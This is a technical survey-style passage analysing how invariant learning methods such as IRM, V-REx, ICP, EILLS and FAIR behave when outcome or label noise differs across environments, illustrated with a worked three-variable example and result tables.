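The main gap in the evidence is that every trial uses the same three noise scales, so running more trials like these wouldn't help. The experiment compares equal outcome noise with a 625-fold difference in variance, with no levels in between. The running example has a fourfold difference, and the creatinine measurements suggested a factor of about 1.8. REx's performance at these levels has to be calculated from the formulas.

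### ICP in the original experiments

ICP looks for sets of inputs whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. In the original comparison, Arjovsky and colleagues found that ICP rejected most inputs as causes, so its weights had large errors on the causal inputs and small errors on the non-causal ones. IRM estimated the weights more accurately in all eight tasks.

ICP's small non-causal errors are weak evidence that it works well, because a method that rejects every input has a non-causal error of exactly zero. Its large causal errors are not strong evidence against it either, because unequal outcome noise, hidden confounders and scrambling each violate its assumptions, so only the FOU task meets them all. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that these three features highlight IRM's advantages over ICP.

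### Experiments where REx did as well or better

The REx paper also reports results that favor REx on simulated robots in the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent sees a noisy version of the robot's state, plus a clean copy of one or two state variables multiplied by η. The value of η is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. While learning to act, the agent learns to predict its next three rewards from what it sees and its next three actions. The clean copy helps with this prediction, but its relation to the reward changes with η.

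The REx paper tuned the penalties on balancing a pole on a cart, then ran two other tasks, spinning an object with a finger and making a two-legged robot walk, ten times each. REx earned more reward than both IRM and pooled training. These tasks have natural differences in noise, but they also have differences in which states the agent visits, a change in the distribution of inputs called covariate shift. The paper takes the result to suggest that REx's robustness to covariate shift outweighs its trouble with unequal noise.

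That may be right, but the experiment deliberately varies η and doesn't measure how much the outcome noise differs. More importantly, it probably lacks the mechanism from the running example, where REx can cancel the noise in Y because X2 is an effect of Y. The inputs in this experiment are a copy of the current state, and the rewards come later. Noise that enters after the observation can't affect the inputs, so no predictor can use them to cancel it. REx can therefore do well on these tasks and still fail when an input is an effect of the outcome.

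The same paper tests covariate shift separately by adding it to Colored MNIST in three ways, changing the mix of classes, of digits or of color shades between the training environments. The researchers tried 340 random settings for each setup. When the shifts were strong, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, respectively. These success rates are low for a method whose user can't check the settings against the test environment. With milder shifts, REx succeeded less often than IRM.

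On ordinary benchmarks there is little to choose between the methods. The DomainBed suite trains image classifiers on several data sources and tests them on another. These are the average accuracies on its photograph and drawing data sets, with settings chosen on held-out training data:

| Data set | Pooled training | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
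| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

These sources differ in difficulty. In an earlier experiment on PACS with an older network, REx reached 90% accuracy on photos and 60% on sketches. But a sketch of a dog is still recognizable as a dog, so most of that gap probably comes from unfamiliar images rather than label noise. DomainBed therefore doesn't provide a controlled test of unequal outcome noise.

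Financial data come closer to a natural test, since some years on the stock market are plausibly harder to predict than others. The researchers used 37 published indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise or fall in the following year, treating each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. Average accuracy over 20 splits was 54.6% for pooled training, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for REx, with spreads of 5 to 6 percentage points. None of the methods did much better than chance, so there was little room for a difference between them to appear.

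### Later tests

The REx comparisons date from 2020, and later simulations, including those of Eastwood and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, have often held outcome noise fixed across environments. One later adaptation of the IRM code includes a setting in which only the noise in Y changes, but its scripts run pooled training, ICP and IRM there, not REx.

Słowik, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) proposed six small linear problems as "unit tests" for methods that learn from several environments. In their initial experiments, none of three recent methods passed all six. Problems this small would suit a study that gradually raises the outcome noise in one environment and records when each method starts to rely on effects of the outcome.

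Such a study would be useful for newer methods that combine the two penalties. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) observe that IRM variants often fail to beat well-tuned pooled training. They apply REx's extrapolation to IRM's gradient penalty instead of to the risks, and report better results than existing IRM variants on synthetic structural equations and four image data sets.

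To make the extrapolation work, the method squares each example's gradient before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages first and then squares. At the causal predictor in the running example, the gradient for one example is −2 · X1 · N_Y. It averages zero, but its square averages 4σ_Y,e², which is 4 in A and 16 in B. The new penalty is therefore positive at the causal predictor and larger where the outcome is noisier. Shrinking the predictor toward zero reduces the penalty, so with squared loss the method loses some of IRM's tolerance for unequal noise.

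## Invariant causal prediction and its variance-robust tests

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which is older than REx and IRM, tests which sets of inputs could be the direct causes of Y rather than training a predictor with a penalty. Unequal outcome noise violates the assumptions of both ICP and V-REx. With enough data, ICP rejects every set in A and B, whereas V-REx returns a wrong predictor.

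### Regress, test and intersect

Peters and colleagues go through every subset S of the inputs, including the empty set:

1. Regress Y on the inputs in S.
2. Test whether one linear equation holds in all environments, with the same coefficients, the same error distribution and an error that is independent of the inputs in S. Reject S if the p-value is below a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the inputs that belong to every set the test did not reject.

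Several sets can pass the test at once, so the last step cautiously keeps only the variables they share. If the set of direct causes satisfies the hypothesis in step 2, it passes with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection contains only direct causes. ICP therefore names a false cause with probability at most α, even if the environments are too similar to reveal any causes. In 100 simulated settings with 1,000 data sets each, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept this error rate at 5% or below, while each of six alternatives reached 40% or more in some settings.

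They propose two tests for step 2. The first fits the regression without environment e, predicts the outcomes in e, and uses a Chow test to check whether the errors are larger than expected if all environments shared the same coefficients and noise variance. The second fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals between environments, using a t-test for equal means and an F-test for equal variances. Its overall p-value is twice the smaller of the p-values from those two tests. Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, note that people usually choose the residual test because it is faster.

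### All four sets fail in A and B

The running example has two inputs, so there are four sets to test. All residual means are zero, so only the variances matter. The last column gives the approximate number of observations per environment needed for the F-test at the 2.5% level to reject the set 90% of the time.

| Set | Pooled regression | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Observations needed |
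|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 2 | 5 | 60 |
| {X1} | X1 | 1 | 4 | 26 |
| {X2} | 0.78 X2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1,400 |
| {X1, X2} | 0.29 X1 + 0.71 X2 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 410 |

With unlimited data, ICP rejects all four and has no valid model to report.

The anticausal predictor, which V-REx approaches, is not among ICP's candidates. Its error is −N2, which has the same distribution in A and B, so it would pass a comparison of errors. But N2 is also part of X2, so the error isn't independent of the input (their average product is −1). For a given set, only the least-squares coefficients can satisfy ICP's hypothesis. For {X2} these are 2/3 in A and 5/6 in B, so no single coefficient satisfies the hypothesis in both environments.

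In this three-variable chain, the large-sample answer is empty whenever the variance of the outcome noise differs, whatever other variances change. The set {X1} fails because its error is N_Y. The set {X1, X2} also fails, because it passes only if the variances of N_Y and N2 both stay the same. The set {X2} passes only if the variances of Y and N2 stay the same, which can happen if the variance of N1 falls by exactly as much as that of N_Y rises. In that case the empty set also passes, so the intersection is empty.

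When ICP rejects every set, its output depends on how the intersection of no sets is defined. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, define it as the empty set. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) follows the usual mathematical convention, under which it contains all predictors. On A and B, ICP would then return both X1 and X2 as causes. It is safer to treat the rejection of every set as a separate outcome. In their gene-knockout study, Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set had a p-value above 0.1.

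### With too little data, ICP names the effect

Pfister and colleagues expect ICP to remain conservative when something acts directly on Y, because all sets should fail. Bühlmann makes the same argument for sufficiently large samples. Sample size matters because the true set {X1} has the largest variance ratio in the table, so it fails first as data accumulate, and {X2} fails last.

With 200 observations per environment, the residual test almost always rejects the empty set and {X1}, but it accepts {X2} about four times in five. If it also accepts {X1, X2}, the intersection is still {X2}. ICP therefore identifies X2, an effect, as a cause about 80% of the time, at a nominal error rate of 5%. With 1,000 observations per environment, it still does so about 20% of the time. Requiring a p-value above 0.1 doesn't help much, since {X2} passes about 70% of the time with 200 observations.

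This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the true set satisfies the hypothesis. But it means that a non-empty answer from ICP is not evidence that the outcome noise was equal.

The residual test needs many observations to reject {X2} because it does not use the change in slope from 2/3 to 5/6. A direct comparison of the slopes at the 2.5% level would detect this change about 95% of the time with 200 observations. Pfister and colleagues show that the Chow test also detects differences in coefficients at a slower rate than necessary. A slope difference of δ adds only about δ² to the squared prediction errors, so small differences are hard to detect from those errors. Pfister and colleagues recommend testing the coefficients and the residual variance separately and combining the two p-values.

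### Versions that drop the regression requirement

Some variants of ICP select the effect even with unlimited data. Peters and colleagues describe one for settings where a hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. The causal predictor's error is then correlated with the inputs, so they drop the independence requirement and require only that some coefficients on S give errors with the same distribution in every environment. In A and B, the coefficients (0, 1) meet this requirement. The sets {X2} and {X1, X2} pass, while the empty set and {X1} fail, so the variant selects {X2}. Its coverage guarantee assumes that the hidden variable and the noise in Y have the same joint distribution in every environment.

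Martinet, Strzalkowski and Engelhardt (2022), in *Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space for Invariant Causal Prediction*, drop the same requirement, but their aim is to reduce the number of tests ICP needs for p inputs from 2^p to p. For each input, they look for a function of the other inputs that gives the residuals the same distribution in every environment. If none exists, they declare the input a cause. Their measure of the difference between distributions is zero only when the distributions are identical.

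In A and B, the predictor X2 achieves this without using X1, so X1 doesn't count as a cause. No function of X1 alone can do it, because the residual variances always differ by 3. The method therefore selects X2 as the only cause if the coefficients are bounded. Without a bound, a huge coefficient on X1 would make the difference in noise negligible, and the method would find no causes. Like ICP, the method assumes the same noise distribution in every environment, but violating this assumption does more harm here because the method has no regression fit to rule out the anticausal predictor.

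*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) compares a new search method with ICP and with the method of Martinet and colleagues. It does not test this weakness, because its simulations change only how the inputs are generated and keep the mechanism for Y fixed.

### Which nonlinear tests notice a change in noise

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) replaces the linear hypothesis with the more general one that Y is independent of the environment given the inputs in S. X1 fails this condition in A and B, because an outcome far from X1 probably came from B. The paper considers six tests, and whether a test detects the failure depends on what it compares.

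| Test | What it compares | Result for {X1} in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel conditional independence | Dependence between Y and the environment, given S | Rejects |
| Residual prediction | Whether S and the environment help predict the residuals | Accepts if it predicts only their mean, rejects if it also predicts their size |
| Invariant environment prediction | Accuracy in guessing the environment, with and without Y | Rejects: 66% with Y, 50% without |
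| Invariant target prediction | Accuracy in predicting Y, with and without the environment | Accepts |
| Invariant residual distribution | Distribution of pooled residuals in each environment | Rejects |
| Invariant conditional quantile prediction | How often Y exceeds a pooled quantile in each environment | Rejects: 2.9% in A and 17.1% in B exceed the 90th percentile |

Heinze-Deml and colleagues write that the residual distribution test assumes homoscedasticity and that the quantile test doesn't. The quantile test allows noise to vary with the *inputs*, as long as it varies in the same way in every environment. It still detects noise that varies with the *environment*, and they count this as an advantage over invariant target prediction. But it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to keep X1 in A and B.

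Invariant target prediction ignores differences in noise level because knowing the environment doesn't improve a prediction of Y when only the noise differs. The paper's example is Y = X² + E · η, where E is the environment variable and η is noise, so the best prediction of Y is X² for every value of E.

In the running example, this test can also reject the wrong sets, {X2} and {X1, X2}. Knowing the environment reduces the average squared error from 0.78 to 0.75 for {X2} and from 0.71 to 0.65 for {X1, X2}. These reductions come entirely from letting the slopes differ between environments. One of the paper's implementations is an additive model, which can give each environment its own offset but not its own slope. With that model, the error would not improve for any set, and the test would accept all four.

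The paper's simulations favored a version of the residual distribution test that checks the residuals' location and variance. The simulated interventions did not change the target's own equation, so this recommendation doesn't extend to data like A and B.

### Testing slopes without testing the variance

Bühlmann considers the case where the coefficients stay fixed while the residual distribution changes, and suggests testing only the part that should be invariant. Here the test has to compare the regression coefficients. Only omitting the F-test from the residual test would let all four sets pass, because the residual means are zero for every set.

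With two environments, let E be 0 in A and 1 in B, and fit

```
Y = α + β·X_S + E·(α' + β'·X_S) + error
```

The set S passes if α' and β' are both zero. A Wald test checks this by comparing the estimates with their standard errors. The usual standard errors assume one error variance throughout, so they have to be replaced. For a single centered input with values x_i and residuals r_i, the two estimates of the slope's variance are

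```
usual:    s² / Σ x_i²
robust:   Σ x_i² r_i² / (Σ x_i²)²
```

where s² is the average squared residual, up to a small correction. The robust version uses the residuals where they occur, so it stays valid in large samples when some observations are noisier than others.

How much this matters depends on the sample sizes. For {X1}, the difference between the two slopes has variance 1/n_A + 4/n_B. The usual formula gives the same value when n_A = n_B. With 900 observations in A and 100 in B, the true variance is 0.041, but the usual formula gives 0.014. A test at the 5% level then rejects {X1}, the correct set, about 25% of the time. With the sample sizes reversed, the usual formula gives too large a value. The test then almost never rejects {X1}, but it loses power against the wrong sets.

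Two extensions of ICP contain most of this test. The separate coefficient test of Pfister and colleagues is one half of it. But they find their critical values by simulating from a model with normal noise and constant variance over time, so keeping only the coefficient test would not make their method robust.

Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, extend ICP to outcomes that are categories, counts or survival times, using a broad family of regression models called transformation models. One of their tests, TRAM-Wald, checks whether the environment's main effects and interactions with the inputs are zero, as in the equation above. The paper's guarantee assumes that the mechanism for Y is the same in every environment, so it doesn't cover unequal noise. In A and B, the test would also need a robust estimate of the coefficients'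 variance.

Their more general test, TRAM-GCM, predicts both Y and the environment from S and checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. With ordinary linear regression, it doesn't reject {X1} just because the noise differs, but it also can't reject {X2} in A and B. The slope is higher in B, so B's outcomes lie above A's when X2 is positive and below them when X2 is negative, and these differences cancel on average. They generally wouldn't cancel if the mean of X1 shifted.

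Other variants let the coefficients vary but keep the noise fixed. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) lets the coefficients differ completely between environments, as when a disease's risk factors vary by country. It requires the noise distribution to be the same in every environment and tests whether it is. In A and B, the residual variances differ for all four sets even when each environment has its own regression, so this method would reject all four.

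*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) replaces ICP's significance test with a Bayesian test based on a hierarchical model, which treats the environments' parameters as related but not necessarily identical. It still makes the strong invariance assumption that Y given the chosen inputs has the same distribution in every environment, which rules out unequal outcome noise. A test that compared only slopes, Bayesian or not, would accept {X1} in A and B, but the method's stated assumption would be false there.

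### What a robust test gives up

A test of intercepts and slopes rejects {X2} and {X1, X2} in A and B and accepts {X1}. It also accepts the empty set, because the mean of Y is zero in both environments. ICP intersects the accepted sets, so it again returns the empty set. If the mean of X1 also shifts between environments, the mean of Y shifts with it, and the test rejects the empty set.

| What the test compares | Sets accepted in A and B | Sets accepted if the mean of X1 also shifts |
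|---|---|---|
| Residual means and variances | None | None |
| Residual means only | All four | {X1} and {X1, X2} |
| Intercepts and slopes | Empty set and {X1} | {X1} |

If the shift is large enough to detect, both tests that ignore the variance lead ICP to the right answer. With 200 observations per environment, the test needs a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations of X1 to reject the empty set 90% of the time at the 5% level.

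The robust test can also miss causes that standard ICP finds when the outcome noise is equal. Suppose that N_Y and N2 keep variance 1 and that N1 has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, so standard ICP rejects the empty set. It accepts {X1} and {X1, X2} and correctly reports X1. A test of intercepts and slopes accepts the empty set and so reports nothing. Peters and colleagues prove that changing the noise of every variable except Y, one at a time, is enough to identify all direct causes, but that result relies on comparing variances. Without that comparison, environments help identify causes in this way only if the means of the causes differ between them.

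When the intersection is empty, we can sometimes still learn about the causes from the sets that pass. Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied ICP to United Nations data on fertility rates, with continents as environments. Three sets of inputs passed, with no input common to all three. But each contained infant mortality or under-five mortality, which are closely related, so at least one of these should be a cause if the assumptions hold. The paper calls such a group a defining set. No defining set exists when the empty set passes, so this approach can't recover X1 from A and B.

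Another option is to keep the strict test but allow some environments to violate it, which Peters and colleagues suggest for cases where interventions on Y are rare. If at most V environments are affected, a set passes when it is invariant across some group of environments that omits at most V. With only A and B and V = 1, every set passes, because any set is invariant across a single environment. Suppose a third environment is like A except that N1 has variance 9. The sets {X1} and {X1, X2} are invariant across this environment and A, the other two sets fail in every pair, and ICP returns X1. This approach works when most environments share the same outcome noise, but not when each has its own level.

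### Choosing the best invariant set

ICP returns the empty set under the slope test because the test accepts both the empty set and {X1}, and ICP takes the intersection of the accepted sets. IRM's test also accepts both the zero predictor and the causal one, but IRM then picks the one with the lower risk.

Nguyen and Sabuncu bring this idea to ICP. They choose the invariant set with the smallest error, because no set that excludes the effects of Y predicts Y better than its direct causes do. However, their two algorithms return the empty set immediately if it passes the test, so combining them with a slope test would still return the empty set for A and B. Both algorithms assume that the environment does not act directly on Y.

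Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), from Fan and colleagues, minimizes the average risk plus γ times a penalty, rather than accepting or rejecting sets. For each input with a nonzero coefficient, the penalty averages the product of that input and the prediction error within each environment, squares that average, and then averages the squares over the environments. At (1, 0), the only such product is X1 times N_Y, which averages 0 in both A and B, so the penalty is 0. At (0, 1), the product of X2 and −N2 averages −1 in both, so the penalty is 1. Neither value depends on the size of the outcome noise.

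Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend this approach to nonlinear prediction with a method called FAIR. One neural network predicts Y. In each environment, an opposing function tries to find a pattern in the errors, using only the inputs that the predictor uses. If the predictor is g and S_g is its set of inputs, the best opponents turn the penalty into

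```
½ Σ E_e[(g(X) − E_e[Y | S_g])²]
```

The penalty is zero only if g equals the conditional mean of Y given those inputs in every environment. At (1, 0) it is 0. At (0, 1) the conditional mean is (2/3)X2 in A and (5/6)X2 in B, and the penalty is ½(1/3 + 1/6) = 1/4. Gu and colleagues explicitly allow the error variance to differ between environments, because they require only the conditional mean to stay the same.

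| Predictor | Average risk in A and B | EILLS penalty | FAIR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 3.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal (1, 0) | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Anticausal (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Best single slope on X2 (0, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Pooled (0.29, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

EILLS selects the causal predictor when γ is above about 17, and FAIR, which adds up the risks instead of averaging them, does so when γ is above 124. In both cases, the last alternative to be ruled out as γ increases is a predictor that uses only X2, because the best slope on X2 changes so little between A and B. Above these thresholds, both methods reach (1, 0) exactly, whereas IRMv1 only approaches it as its penalty grows.

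In a finite sample, γ can also be too large, as IRM's λ can. For EILLS with n observations per environment, the zero predictor starts to minimize the objective at roughly γ = 0.8n. With 1,000 observations per environment, the usable range for γ is therefore about 17 to 800.

Gu and colleagues avoid EILLS's search over subsets by replacing the choice of inputs with a smooth approximation and training both sides by gradient steps. They prove that FAIR can recover the invariant function from as few as two environments, provided that no other set of inputs looks equally invariant. NegDRO also avoids the search, but it needs the outcome noise to be equal across environments.

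Fan's and Gu's groups both criticize ICP for often returning the empty set. Choosing the invariant predictor with the lowest risk avoids that but removes a safeguard. If the variances of N_Y and N2 both rise from 1 to 4, EILLS and FAIR prefer (1/2, 1/2) to the causal predictor, as IRM does. ICP with a slope test accepts the empty set, {X1} and {X1, X2}, whose intersection is empty, so it reports no causes. Standard ICP rejects all four sets, and it rejects {X1, X2} because the residual variance rises from 0.5 to 2.

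## Label noise in classification and deep networks

In regression, outcome noise can widen the scatter of Y without changing its mean, and IRM finds the causal predictor in A and B because the mean given X1 is the same in both. For a yes-or-no outcome, where Y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The mean therefore determines the whole distribution, so any change in the noise also changes the mean.

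The running example shows this if we predict only whether Y is positive. When X1 = 1, Y is positive with probability 84% in A and 69% in B, because the larger noise in B pushes Y below zero more often. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, IRM should do better than REx when some environments are noisier. This is true for A and B with the original Y, but not when the outcome is only whether Y is positive.

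### Two flip rates

The calculation is simpler for colored digits. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and a digit's shape determines its label. Random flips then reverse 10% of the labels in one environment and 30% in the other. If η is the flip rate, the mean label given the shape is 1 − 2η times the original label, so the factor is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second.

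Take a predictor that uses only shape. It assigns log-odds t to the label that the shape indicates, which means a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual label. Since every flip costs an extra t, the expected loss is

```
R(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)) + ηt
```

The risks in the two environments differ by 0.2t, so they are equal only when t = 0. The model then predicts 50% for every image, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Pooled training, with an average flip rate of 20%, gives t = ln 4 and losses of 0.36 and 0.64. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists collapse to invariant but uninformative features as one way invariance objectives fail, and a constant prediction is the extreme case.

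With a finite penalty, V-REx gets there gradually:

| β | t | Probability given to the shape's label | Loss, 10% flips | Loss, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 1.39 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 71% | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 56% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Accuracy stays the same despite the decline. Because t is positive at every finite β, the predictor still chooses the shape's label and is right 90% and 70% of the time in every row.

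MM-REx reaches the constant prediction at a finite strength. Its objective equals the loss at a flip rate of 0.3 + 0.2k, which is 50% at k = 1. At that rate, shape does not help predict the label, and the constant prediction, t = 0, is the exact minimum for every k ≥ 1.

Even a small difference in flip rates can matter, because its effect depends on β times the square of the difference. With rates of 19% and 21%, β = 10,000 would reduce t to 0.24, as β = 100 does here. In one of its experiments on colored digits, the REx paper drew penalty weights at random between 100 and 1,000,000.

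The same sensitivity explains why IRM kept only the zero predictor when Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error. Only the changes to the flip rates for shape, which became 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, could rule out the predictor that uses shape alone.

### A color that follows the final label

We now add a color that disagrees with the final label 25% of the time in both environments, regardless of shape. The best predictor that uses only color has log-odds of ln 3 and a loss of 0.562 in each environment.

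No predictor with equal risks has a lower loss than color alone, even if it combines color and shape. A predictor's risk is linear in the flip rate, so if it is the same at 10% and 30%, it is also the same at 50%. At 50%, shape carries no information about the label, and the lowest possible loss is the 0.562 that color gives. V-REx with a strong penalty therefore ends up using color alone.

The last column of the table shows the loss if color later disagrees with the label 90% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped.

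| Predictor | 10% flips | 30% flips | Average | Color reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, t = ln 4 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Color, log-odds ln 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| Both (pooled training) | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Constant | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Color has the same role as X2 in A and B, and again nothing in the data indicates that its relation to the label might reverse. If it does, the color predictor is right only 10% of the time. The pooled predictor gives shape slightly more weight than color and is still right 90% of the time, but its loss is no better than that of a constant prediction.

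### IRM also chooses color

Shape fails IRM's test here because its best log-odds are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 at 10% flips and ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 at 30%, so no single final predictor is optimal in both environments. Color passes because its best log-odds are ln 3 in both. The only other option that passes is the constant prediction, which has a higher loss, so IRM selects color.

Changing the loss function from log loss to squared loss wouldn't help. Kamath and colleagues prove that under either one, features are invariant exactly when the mean label given those features is the same in every environment. IRMv1's gradient test also rejects shape. For the shape predictor, the gradient is

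```
g = t · (η − 1/(1 + e^t))
```

which is −0.14 and 0.14 at the pooled value of t, and zero in both environments only at t = 0.

However, as long as both flip rates are below 50%, the best yes-or-no guess from shape alone is the label that the shape indicates in both environments. If IRM used error rate instead of log loss, shape and color would each pass the test, and IRM would select shape because its average error is 20%, compared with 25% for color. A predictor that used both would fail, because when shape and color disagree, the best decision follows shape in the environment with 10% flips and color in the one with 30%.

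IRMv1 can't use this. If the risk were the error rate, its penalty would be zero for every predictor, because multiplying log-odds by a positive number never changes a decision.

Lopsided errors can change even the decision. When annotators in one environment miss 60% of the true positives, most images of positive cases there have negative labels.

### When no input depends on the flips

In the example, color depends on the final label, as a treatment might depend on a recorded diagnosis. But often the inputs exist before anyone labels them. An image, for instance, does not depend on an annotator's later mistake. In regression, this second kind of label noise was harmless.

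Binary labels are the worst case for penalties that equalize risk when noise differs across environments. Suppose that two environments are identical except that annotators flip 10% of the labels in one and 30% in the other. If they flipped 50%, the recorded labels would be random, and no predictor could have an expected cross-entropy loss below 0.693. Because risk is linear in the flip rate, a predictor with equal risks at 10% and 30% would have the same risk at 50%, so its risk can't be below 0.693 in either environment. A strong V-REx penalty therefore pushes the model toward predicting a probability of 0.5 for every image, however many good features the images contain.

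Unequal label noise also affects IRM. Given any features, flipping multiplies the mean label by 0.8 in one environment and by 0.4 in the other, so the two means agree only if the original mean is zero. Only features that don't help predict the label therefore pass IRM's invariance test.

Noise affects classification differently from regression because the losses differ. Under squared error, independent noise added to Y raises every predictor's risk by the same amount. In classification, a flipped label raises the loss of a confident predictor more than that of a less confident one, so training can narrow the gap in risk between environments by making the predictor less confident.

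### Networks that memorize

These calculations use expected losses, but the penalties used in training depend on losses on the training examples. A large network can memorize those examples, including the ones with flipped labels, and bring its training loss close to zero in every environment. The training losses are then nearly equal and their gradients nearly zero, so the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are both small.

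In an appendix to the REx paper, pooled training on Colored MNIST eventually made both penalty terms very small, although neither was in its objective. Equal training losses are therefore weak evidence that a large network has learned stable features, because a network that has memorized its data also has equal losses. Yoshida and Slavakis likewise conclude that IRMv1 is prone to overfitting and doesn't reliably produce invariance.

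The timing of the penalty matters for the same reason. A penalty that is strong before the network has learned anything useful pushes it toward a constant prediction, while one that comes after memorization has little signal left to use. On Colored MNIST the best time was after about 100 passes through the data, when the gap between training and validation accuracy began to widen. The paper suggests using that gap as a guide, but bases the idea on patterns in one task and leaves further tests to later work.

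Unequal flip rates undermine this guide. At the recommended moment, the network has learned shape and color but has not yet memorized the flipped labels, so the difference in flip rates still affects its losses. A strong V-REx penalty would then push the network toward color or a constant prediction. Delaying the penalty until the gap in losses disappears would make it ineffective.

### The same noise everywhere

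Label noise can also make the penalties useful. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) added random label noise to several data sets and compared pooled training with methods that use environment labels. They argue that noise makes pooled training rely more on spurious features, and that IRM and V-REx resist this because they memorize less.

Their theory concerns a linear classifier with more weights than training examples, which can fit every label. Gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorized example makes the weights larger. Let γ be the share of examples in which a spurious feature matches the label before noise. Out of n examples, a classifier has to memorize

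```
using the stable feature:     nη
using the spurious feature:   n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η)
```

With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, these numbers are 0 and 10 without noise, and 250 and 255 with 25% noise. Noise halves the advantage of the stable feature, from ten examples to five. If the stable feature also needs larger weights to begin with, as Qiao and Low assume, training can favor the spurious one. More data helps because this advantage grows with n.

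To explain why IRMv1 memorizes less, they analyze its gradient for one example at a time. Let φ be the log-odds that the network assigns to the recorded label and p the corresponding probability. Their formula then amounts to multiplying the ordinary gradient by

```
1 − 2λφ(1 − p)(1 − φp)
```

At λ = 100 this factor is negative when p is between about 50.3% and 78%, so training pushes these predictions back toward 50%. They suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data get past this barrier. Above 78%, though, the factor is greater than 1, so the penalty speeds up the fitting once a network has crossed the barrier. The analysis is also only a rough guide to real training, because IRMv1 averages the gradient over an environment before squaring it.

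V-REx resists memorization differently. If a network memorizes examples in one environment, its loss there falls below the average across environments, and a strong penalty reverses the gradient for that environment. Qiao and Low compare this to unlearning.

The experiments testing these ideas used Colored MNIST with its usual color rates and varied the share of flipped labels. The memorized share in the table is the percentage of mislabeled training examples for which the network reproduced the wrong label.

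| Noise rate | Accuracy: pooled | IRM | V-REx | Memorized: pooled | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.7% | – | – | – |
| 5% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 27% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 84.1% | 32% | 17% | 17% |
| 15% | 63.1% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 54% | 32% | 18% |
| 25% | 39.5% | 73.2% | 57.8% | 75% | 27% | 41% |

Without noise, a penalty gave no benefit. At 25% noise, pooled training fell below chance, while IRM and V-REx stayed above it. The ranking of those two is uncertain, because IRM's average comes from three trials and has a standard error of 9 points. Qiao and Low also chose the settings using a small validation set from the test environment, which someone facing an unknown environment wouldn't have.

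Networks trained with IRM and V-REx for four times as long at 25% noise still didn't memorize most of the wrong labels, even though memorizing all of them would have given zero loss everywhere. This is compatible with the REx paper's demonstration that the penalties can vanish, because the demonstration used no penalty during training. A strong penalty can keep a network from memorizing wrong labels, but it has little effect once the network has memorized them.

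The advantage mostly disappeared on photographs and drawings. The table shows results with 10% label noise. The first two rows give accuracy on the worst group, such as land birds in front of water, and the others give average accuracy on an unseen domain.

| Data set | Pooled | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ (bird type, misleading background) | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA+ (hair color, correlated with gender) | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
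| PACS | 82.0% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| VLCS | 75.0% | 74.6% | 75.0% |

Part of the reason may be that the methods differed less in how much they memorized. On Waterbirds+, networks memorized 28% of the wrong labels under pooled training, 27% under IRM and 25% under V-REx. Qiao and Low attribute the small differences to pretrained networks and early stopping, which leave less time for memorization. They add that the strength with which the spurious feature predicts the label differs by less than 2 percentage points between environments in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, so the penalties have little variation to act on.

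All these experiments used the same noise rate in every training environment. Shape was therefore equally reliable in all of them, as V-REx requires, and Qiao and Low describe its theory as covering a consistent noise level. With unequal rates, the unlearning effect can become harmful. At the pooled shape predictor in the flip-rate example, V-REx reverses the gradient in the environment with the better labels (10% flips) once β exceeds about 7, and the network then unlearns shape in that environment.

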